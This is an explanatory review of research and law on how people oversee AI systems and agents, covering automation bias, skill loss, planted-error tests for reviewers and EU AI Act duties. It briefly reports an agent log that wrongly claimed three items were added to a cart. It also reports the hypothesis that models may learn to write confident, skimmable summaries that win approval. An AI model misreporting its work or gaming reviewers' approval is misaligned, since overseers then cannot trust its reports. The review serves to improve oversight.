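Someone who supervises an agent has to check what it did as well as its final answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants could read a log of every step, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that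 said the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

The researchers then compared three shorter displays. People found the most errors with a specification of what the task required, fewer with an answer with citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by pointing out that the agent's process had been reasonable.

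For the last study, the researchers built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors considerably faster with it (Hedges' *g* = −0.65, on the same scale as in the studies by Vaccaro and colleagues), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, users would probably rate a display highly if it made them faster and more confident, even if it didn't make them more accurate.

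*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault, and they felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that users can describe lapses in their oversight but may not notice them as they happen. Asking operators whether an explanation helps them is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it does.

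### Plans as explanations

An agent's plan explains its work in advance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers treat plans as a "faithful proxy" for what an agent will do. Their warning is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reported in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as choosing efficient oversight over perfect oversight.

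The interviews are good evidence that some skilled users have these habits, but cannot show how often agents depart from their plans or how many departures developers miss. Involving users in planning may not be enough to produce appropriate trust. It did not do so in research by He and colleagues, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found developers who were more careful. They put most of their supervision into the plan and had agents help write it, to expose hidden assumptions before work began. Some used disagreements between agents to find weak points. The developers also listed what the agent should not do, and kept the plan in view throughout because they did not rely on the agent to remember it.

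These developers used the plan as a standard for the agent's work, which seems safer than using it as a forecast. A reviewer with a list of things the agent must not do can check the finished work against that list, whether or not the agent followed its plan.

### Why explanations can fail

One likely cause is information overload. The red notice in the apartment experiment helped by directing people's attention to the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which were already on the screen. Agent logs make the problem worse, and participants in the browser study complained that the text was long and repetitive.

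Fluent writing can also persuade people without informing them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In the radiology experiment, doctors followed correct diagnoses 90.8 per cent of the time when the step-by-step reasoning was sound and 94.0 per cent when it contained errors. The doctors may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves, but they do not seem to have relied much on whether the reasoning was sound.

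The third cause is *verification cost*, the time and effort an operator needs to check an output. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. It takes a while to find the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm 89 × 97 in seconds. With the logic questions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, however, participants had to do most of the reasoning a question required to tell whether a two-sentence argument for an answer was valid. Many people will skip that work if the argument sounds sensible.

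A quick check is useless if it gives the same result whether the model's answer is right or wrong, as checking "five employers in one year" would. Confirming that "the extra £500 is from a payslip dated February" is just as quick, and it shows that the flag is wrong.

Explanations that don't replace any other work also add to the reviewers' load. If reading one takes two minutes and the reviewer still needs ten minutes for the claim, 1,000 flags a day will take an extra 33 hours, or nearly five more reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but one needed 39.2 per cent human review to reach the same reliability target and the other needed 29.6 per cent.

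### When explanations help

Explanations are more useful when they point to something the operator can check. In the browser study, people found the most errors with the display of requirements, which they could compare with the answer one by one. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research in which people made better decisions with an AI when they had counterfactual explanations, which often give a reviewer one fact to look up. They also cite work in which wording that expressed uncertainty reduced overreliance.

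The radiologists' results may also fit this pattern, since an expert can compare a line of reasoning with the scan. But the displays in these studies differed in several ways at once, so the studies don't prove that easier checking caused the improvement. The browser study also suggests that quicker checks aren't always more accurate.

### What to put in front of an operator

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which people with relevant expertise oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or under 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for undeserved marks, and they asked for more information about both. The workshops collected participants'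 preferences but did not test whether their designs would help them catch more errors.

Four kinds of information seem worth showing on the screen. The examples below are for the claimant who declared £900 of income when the tax record shows £1,400, and the numbers and dates in them are invented.

| Information | What the reviewer would see | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source evidence | The payslips and tax entries side by side, with their dates highlighted | Partly tested: citations gave middling results in a study of 12 people |
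| Known failure conditions | "This claim includes wages entered late, which the model often misreads" | Tested as a warning on single unusual cases; a general list is only recommended |
| Record on similar cases | "Of the last 200 flags like this one, 60 proved wrong after investigation or appeal" | Only recommended; a confidence figure is the nearest thing tested |
| Last update | "Since 3 June, the model gives more weight to changes of address" | Only recommended |

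The source evidence matters most because a reviewer can use it to find an error that the model's explanation repeats. The screen should show the documents themselves, since people may take a citation as proof without opening it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also recommend showing what an agent looked for and did not find, and which sources it never opened. For this claimant, a note saying "no payslip checked" would be a strong reason to look further.

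Warnings about known failures have the best experimental support of the four. However, the researchers in the apartment experiment knew in advance which apartments were odd, whereas an agency would need software to recognise odd claims. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model for this, but they did not test it.

A reviewer can use the model's record on similar cases to judge how much checking a flag deserves. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people who saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure did better than people or the AI alone. For the product-review tasks, the researchers had adjusted the figures to match how often the AI was right, but a model's own confidence can be badly wrong after drift. Results from investigations and appeals are a better basis for the record, as long as the agency also checks some flags that nobody appealed. A record that counted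 only reviewers' own cancellations would reproduce their mistakes.

The note about the last update is meant to correct habits that reviewers formed on an older version. None of the experiments above tested such a note, but it is easy to add and the agency can remove it after a few weeks. Gaube and colleagues go further and suggest that explanations and displays of uncertainty may be prerequisites for effective oversight. This is also a recommendation, with only limited support from the experiments.

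Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the score reduced the harm from wrong advice in the meal and apartment experiments. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, and hardly helped afterwards. Early advice probably has more influence, whether right or wrong. The agency could therefore ask reviewers for their own judgement on suspensions before showing the model's advice, and show the advice immediately for reminder letters.

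Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, so an interface can hide the full formula, log or reasoning trace until the operator clicks a button. In the meal experiment, people who had to click to see the advice did about as well as those who had to wait for it or give their own answer first.

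## Preparing operators and testing whether they catch errors

A well-designed screen doesn't help a reviewer who is too tired to read it, or whose manager won't let her cancel a suspension. Experiments show fairly clearly that people, including experts, often follow a model's wrong advice. The evidence that they also lose their skills is weaker, and researchers have tested only a few of the proposed remedies. Employers can plant known errors among their operators' cases and count how many the operators catch, without waiting for better research.

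### Four conditions for effective oversight

The EDPS took its four conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that an operator can do this only if she has all four:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
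- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, and gives proper weight to other people's interests.

If each of the four conditions held independently in 90 per cent of cases, all four would hold in only 66 per cent. But they often fail together, because exhaustion can weaken a person's knowledge, self-control and intentions at once.

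Overseers can lack causal power even when an organisation invites scrutiny. In 2020 the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that makes no difference, such as a broken stop button. A button that sends a reviewer's objection to an inbox nobody reads would also be a pseudo-option.

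Operators need training and time to understand a system's outputs well enough to catch errors. Judges and police in the Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed them uncritically. Quotas can lead even trained operators to rely on a system uncritically. A reviewer at the benefits agency who must clear 60 claims in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten, she will have to skip some of the documents.

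Sterz and colleagues give sleep deprivation and a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander as examples of problems with self-control. Both are mostly under the employer's control, even though "self-control" sounds like a matter of character. The EDPS describes content moderators who have seconds to judge violent or abusive material, often without mental health support.

Targets can also distort intentions, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, and so can conflicting roles. For example, a manager who must both invite the strongest candidates to interview and check the hiring software for unfairness may neglect the check when it makes inviting those candidates harder.

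Fear of blame has a similar effect. A reviewer who cancels a correct flag is plainly at fault, but one who confirms a wrong flag can say that she followed the system. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to file a report after each override may discourage people from overriding at all, although having to justify decisions can also make people more careful. The agency could request written reasons for a random sample of both confirmations and cancellations, so that neither choice is easier.

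Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. On this view, it is unfair to blame an operator who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent the harm. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The result doesn't show how well either group performed oversight.

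The definitions don't specify how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because this varies between jobs. An employer can use them to work out why oversight is failing, but not to judge whether it is good enough.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that skills deteriorate without use, so even experienced operators who have spent years watching may be out of practice when they take over. They also need more skill than usual at that point, because the plant is probably behaving strangely.

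Better automation makes this problem worse. A benefits reviewer who spends ten minutes on each claim sees 42 a day. If one flag in five is wrong, she gets about eight chances a day to practise spotting a wrong one. If the model improves so that only one flag in 1,000 is wrong, she gets one chance about every 24 working days. The agency makes far fewer mistakes overall, but she is less prepared to catch the ones that remain.

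Attention fades much faster than skill. Bainbridge cites studies that found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source of information effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, she says, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She also worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to watch automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors would lack that experience. Similarly, the agency's older reviewers assessed claims before the model arrived, while new recruits may only ever have confirmed or cancelled its flags. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, though a finance director is likely to see a system that rarely fails as a reason to cut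 the training budget.

Her argument applies less strongly to a reviewer who reads every flagged claim than to someone who watches a control panel, because the reviewer still does part of the original job. It applies more strongly to people who supervise AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", and suggest that the damage could feed back into the agents. Developers often train models on human feedback, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the models may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This worry is reasonable, but so far only a hypothesis.

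### How often people follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the mammography study that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. The 27 radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each of the 50 mammograms, but the researchers had simulated the product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

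| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Every radiologist saw both correct and incorrect suggestions, so differences between radiologists cannot explain the gap in accuracy between the two. But since every mammogram came with a suggestion, the study doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without one.

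The study also can't show how large the effect is in a real clinic. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, a far higher share than with systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Radiologists in a clinic would see fewer wrong suggestions and might take more care, but they would also have better reason to trust each suggestion.

An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the exact figures may not carry over to practice. Still, the result suggests that reviewers could be too relaxed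 about the 49,000 claims a day that the fraud model doesn't flag.

The best recent evidence about language models comes from a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Some received a language model's ordinary suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six written cases. They could choose whether to consult the model. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group each doctor was in.

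The doctors who received erroneous suggestions reasoned less accurately. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the errors probably caused the difference. The training did not prevent it, but as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm or had no effect. Written cases also leave out much of what a doctor learns from seeing a patient in person.

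AI can still improve decisions overall. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening in which AI supported the radiologists. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary screening, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. Some radiologists may well have followed wrong advice from the AI, but its help more than made up for it.

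In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when the researchers attributed it to an AI system as when they attributed it to a human expert. People may therefore be no more gullible about machines than about human experts, in which case telling staff to distrust AI will not be enough.

### Whether people lose their skills

Sánchez found only one study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after regular AI use. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Endoscopists use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, and the centres had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system with those done without AI in the three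 months after.

The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At face value, the doctors missed adenomas in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier.

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so the fall may have come from differences between the patients in the two periods or from some other change at the clinics. The researchers adjusted for several factors and the link remained, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt, which might be easier to reverse. The study doesn't show which of these explains the fall, or whether it lasted.

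The loss also has to be weighed against the benefit of AI while it is running. In a separate trial with 685 patients, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The two studies involved different patients, so subtracting one study's figures from the other's would be misleading. But a clinic whose AI always works could still find more adenomas than it did before using AI, even if its doctors' unaided skills declined. The patients at risk would be those examined when the AI is unavailable.

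### Remedies and their cost in time

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to support people who oversee AI agents. They argue for these methods but don't test them, and most come from earlier research on automation. The table applies several to the invented agency, which needs 24 reviewers to check 1,000 flags a day at ten minutes each. The costs in the table are estimates.

| Remedy | State of the evidence | Cost to the agency |
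|---|---|---|
| Reviewers record a judgement before seeing the score | Tested: it reduced the harm from wrong advice in short experiments | One extra minute per claim: two or three more reviewers |
| A 30-second pause before the advice appears | Tested in an experiment about meals, with similar results | About one more reviewer |
| Training on real examples of the model's failures | Tested: the EDPS cites research in which it reduced automation bias | One day per reviewer for each major update |
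| Ten minutes' break in every hour | Proposed for AI oversight; older studies of attention support it | Five more reviewers |
| Rotation between tasks | Proposed | Little working time, but staff must learn other jobs |
| Half a day of unaided work each fortnight | Proposed; the endoscopy study is a reason to try it | About one more reviewer |

Adopting everything in the table would take about ten more reviewers, an increase of around 40 per cent. The agency bought the model partly to save staff time, so it will have to choose between saving that time and adopting every measure.

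Recording a judgement first is supported by the best evidence, so the agency should do it at least for suspensions. Training on the model's own failures costs less and is probably more useful than a general course on AI. The trial of trained doctors gives no reason to expect much from a general course, though it doesn't show that such courses are worthless.

Unaided practice can require less extra work than it seems to, because the agency already needs people to check a random sample of unflagged claims, and they can do this without seeing the score. The agency should mix in some flagged claims with the score hidden, because otherwise reviewers would see very little fraud. Bainbridge recommended something similar in 1983, with operators controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practising on a simulator if that was impossible. She added that nobody can practise handling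 an unknown fault. Training should therefore include solving unfamiliar problems as well as following procedures.

Reviewers could also handle some appeals. Bainbridge argued that people develop working knowledge only by using it and getting feedback, and a reviewer who confirms a flag normally never learns whether she was right. On appeals she would meet honest claimants who had been wrongly flagged. In the opinion piece *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that professionals also learn by consulting one another, and that a confidently worded AI answer may discourage them from asking. A weekly discussion of difficult claims would be an easy way to counter this, though nobody seems to have tested whether it helps people catch errors.

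Some of the most important changes require no operator training. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that reward volume and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. A pause before each decision will mostly frustrate a reviewer whose bonus depends on how many claims she closes.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Many organisations point to how rarely their staff override a model as evidence that the model works. Suppose that the advisers in Poland's employment service changed 10 of every 1,000 of its algorithm's classifications of job seekers, and that every change was right. This invented figure fits two very different situations:

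| Per 1,000 job seekers | Good algorithm, careful advisers | Poor algorithm, passive advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classifications | 10 | 200 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong classifications that remain | 0 | 190 |

In Poland, the advisers' heavy workloads and lack of training were good reasons to suspect that a low override rate meant they were missing errors. The system also presented its results in a way that made them hard to check against a person's circumstances. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In those managers' offices, a low override rate would mainly show that staff were following instructions.

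A high override rate is no more informative. Sterz and colleagues mention research suggesting that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether, over time, reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or whether reviewers stop seeking extra information about serious cases. Either change could mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention, but they also get faster as they learn the job. To find out which it is, the agency has to give them cases whose right answers it already knows.

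### Planting errors

Airports already do this. Software for *threat image projection* inserts pictures of fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener at once whether she caught or missed them. The benefits agency could run a similar test as follows:

1. Collect flags that appeals or investigations have shown to be wrong. Change the identifying details, and check that each file still contains the evidence a reviewer would need. Include errors that look plausible as well as obvious ones.
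2. Prepare the same number of flags that investigators have confirmed as correct.
3. Tell reviewers that tests will take place, but not when. Assign the cases at random to different reviewers, days and hours of the shift.
4. Keep the planted claims out of the payment system and out of the data that the software company uses for retraining.
5. Record each decision, how long it took, the hour of the shift and which documents the reviewer opened. Then tell her the right answer.

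The test includes correct flags because a reviewer could catch every planted error by cancelling everything. Rejecting good advice is also a danger. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult written cases, doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors with access may have dismissed correct suggestions, though the trial did not test this explanation.

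Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting 40 wrong flags over a month of 20 working days would avoid this, because it would add only two a day to about 1,000 real ones. If the test also included 40 correct flags, it would take about 13 hours of reviewers' time a month, or 0.4 per cent of the total.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of the 40 errors. The catch rate is 75 per cent, but the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because 40 is a small sample. Wilson's formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval:

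(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate (0.75), *n* is the number of planted errors (40) and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 60 to 86 per cent. If 200 of the day's 1,000 flags are wrong, reviewers could be letting through about 28 to 80 wrongful suspensions a day. With 160 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to 68 to 81 per cent.

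The formula assumes that cases are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if a few reviewers account for most of the misses. The test also provides almost no information about any one reviewer, because 40 errors shared among 24 reviewers is fewer than two each on average.

The agency should then break the results down by hour of the shift. These figures are invented:

| | Hours 1–2 | Hours 3–5 | Hours 6–7 | Whole shift |
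|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 12 of 14 (86%) | 10 of 13 (77%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Correct flags wrongly cancelled | 1 of 14 | 1 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Average time per claim | 11 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 9.4 minutes |

Reviewers seem to rush and miss more errors towards the end of the day, much as Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. But the difference between catching 12 of 14 planted errors and catching 8 of 13 could easily be chance. To be likely to detect a real fall in the catch rate from 85 to 60 per cent, the agency would need about 50 planted errors in each period, which it could get by combining several months of results.

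Planted errors show only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error the agency already knows about, so the agency still needs its random samples and appeals. They also don't show whether staff could screen claims by themselves if the model failed. The agency could test that by having staff screen a batch of claims for a day with the model switched off and timing their work.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results to judge staff. Staff may also try to improve the score itself, for instance by learning to recognise planted claims. The agency can reduce both risks by reporting results by team and not using them to decide pay.

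### Acting on a poor result

The agency should decide what catch rate it will accept before it runs the test. If it chooses 80 per cent, a result of 75 per cent, with an interval from 60 to 86, doesn't show whether the true rate meets that standard. The agency should then plant more errors and protect claimants in the meantime.

The agency could have a second person review every proposed suspension without seeing the first reviewer's decision. If each catches 75 per cent of errors, about 6 per cent would get past both, or more if they tend to miss the same errors. Second reviews would double the review time, so the agency might limit them to claimants who would struggle most without the money.

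Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a rotation or more training. These suit tiredness or ignorance, but a reviewer may miss an error for other reasons. If she never opened the payslips, the agency should look at her workload and targets before retraining her. If she opened them and misread the dates, training will probably help. If she noticed the mistake and confirmed the flag anyway, the agency needs to find out what she thought would happen if she cancelled it. The EDPS recommends the same approach after a real failure, when investigators should ask why the system left the person who missed a critical alert with an unmanageable number of alerts.

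The agency should then repeat the test with new errors. If reviewers still miss too many, the agency should no longer count them as a safeguard. It could stop the model from proposing suspensions, or allow proposals only for the kinds of claim on which reviewers do catch the model's mistakes.

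## Meeting legal duties while good practice is unsettled

An agency should stop counting its reviewers as a safeguard if they miss too many planted errors, but the law may still require it to employ them. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but does not specify how well the overseers must perform. The technical standards that should supply the detail are late, and some financial regulators now doubt that a person can approve everything an AI agent does. For the next few years, a deployer will have to decide for itself what oversight is adequate and keep the evidence for its choice.

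### Who owes what under the AI Act

Most of the relevant duties fall on providers and deployers of *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. If the benefits agency were in an EU country, its fraud model would almost certainly be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits.

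The Act's use of "operator" can confuse people. As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the term means a provider, deployer, importer or similar organisation. A reviewer at the agency is instead a "natural person" responsible for oversight.

| Article | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions that let the deployer interpret and use the system properly |
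| 14 | Provider | Deployer and its reviewers | A system that people can oversee effectively |
| 26 | Deployer | Affected people, staff, provider and authorities | Competent overseers, monitoring, logs, warnings and suspension when necessary |
| 72 | Provider | Authorities, who can check that it does this | Continuing collection and analysis of data on performance |
| 73 | Provider | National authority | Reports of serious incidents |
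| 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the decision and the system's role in it |

Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also cover the training data and how well the system performs for particular groups. The agency could rely on this to ask whether its model was trained on any claims by delivery workers, though "where appropriate" gives the software company some room to refuse.

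Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A software company could therefore meet part of its duty by writing "a trained reviewer should check every flag", which would leave the agency to find the 24 reviewers.

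The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The agency must follow the provider's instructions, choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell claimants that it is using the model. If it has reason to think the model may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the model and promptly inform the provider and the authorities.

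"Reason to think" requires less evidence than proof, so this rule favours stopping a system before anyone knows the cause of a problem, which Knight Capital's technicians failed to do. In the invented case of the misread dates, the agency would have had reason to act once a reviewer found the same mistake in a few claims. It is less clear whether restoring the previous version would count as suspending the system, because Article 26 has no rule about rollbacks.

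Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data about the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but ten if someone has died and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

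The reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors badly may still report on time. Article 73 also forbids the provider to alter the system before telling the authorities if the change could affect a later investigation of the cause. A company that wants to repair a model quickly should therefore first save an unaltered copy of the faulty version.

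Article 86 gives an affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The right applies to most Annex III systems, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

### When the duties begin

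Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The same dates apply to Articles 13 and 26.

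The postponement's effect on Articles 72, 73 and 86 is less clear. It covers Chapter III, and these articles are in Chapter IX. However, they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III. They will therefore probably have little practical effect before the same two dates, but a cautious provider would have its incident procedure ready earlier.

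Older systems may have longer to comply. Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the original Act, systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 even if their design had not changed. An agency that updates its model every few months could lose the exemption quickly, and would have to work out which update counted as a significant change.

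The amendments also weakened a duty on every provider and deployer. The Act had required them to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", or understanding of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires them only to take measures to support its development. The lawmakers thought the stricter duty unsuitable for some organisations and burdensome for smaller ones. The separate requirement for competent and trained overseers of high-risk systems remains.

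### What the Act leaves open

Article 14 requires that people can "properly understand" a system's capacities and limitations, "as appropriate and proportionate". This could mean that a reviewer only needs to know that the model misreads late wage entries, or that she also needs to know how it combines a missing document with a changed address. The experiments on transparent models give no reason to assume that this extra knowledge would help her catch more errors.

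The requirement on automation bias is weaker still, because the system only has to enable people to remain aware of the bias. Awareness may not change what they do, since a warning did not stop professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment from following a discriminatory model.

The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Suppose two agencies each have 200 wrong flags a day, and their reviewers have the same training and the same power to cancel flags. One agency's reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors and the other's catch 40 per cent, so the first agency wrongly suspends 20 people a day and the second 120. A court might well find the second agency's oversight ineffective, but neither agency can look up the percentage below which a court would do so.

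There is also no limit on caseloads. The "necessary support" that Article 26 requires could reasonably include enough time to open the payslips. But the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and a manager who wants each reviewer to handle 60 claims a day will rely on that provision instead.

Article 14 sets one numerical requirement, for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Countries can drop this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

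Some vagueness is sensible in a law that covers both exam marking and surgical robots. A single required rate of catching errors would be too strict for one and too lax for the other. But the EDPS warns that lawmakers who rely on overly simple assumptions about human oversight can leave providers and deployers with duties that are unclear or lack detail. It calls oversight "effective" when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, which is a much more demanding test than having a trained person and a stop button. The EDPS offers this definition for discussion, not as an interpretation of the law.

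### Standards and official guidance

The EU usually fills such gaps with a *harmonised standard*, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may use another method, but they have to show that it works.

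The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the AI standards, and aimed to have the main ones available by the end of 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council gave the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason for the Omnibus. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission should also request more standards, which would build on the delayed ones, for products that fall under both the AI Act and other safety laws.

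ISO/IEC 42105, an international document that was still a draft in 2025, offers guidance on human oversight of AI systems. An organisation could use it to design a review process, but following it would not create the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the oversight rules, but as first adopted it set no deadline. Some national authorities have issued their own guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline of more than 30 pages on Article 14, though it cannot settle how a court or another country's authority will interpret the article. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, is right that companies still have no agreed test to look up, but her complaint that nobody explains how to carry out or enforce the duty is exaggerated,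 given the Spanish guideline.

Finished standards may not provide one either. They often describe a process, such as how to choose and document a test, and leave the organisation to decide what result is good enough. The delay also has a scientific cause, since the people who monitor AI systems don't yet agree on how to do it.

### What NIST found about current practice

Rao and colleagues based their NIST report on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. They conclude that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still "nascent". This conclusion rests on fairly wide consultation, but the report collects opinions and does not measure how well anyone's monitoring works.

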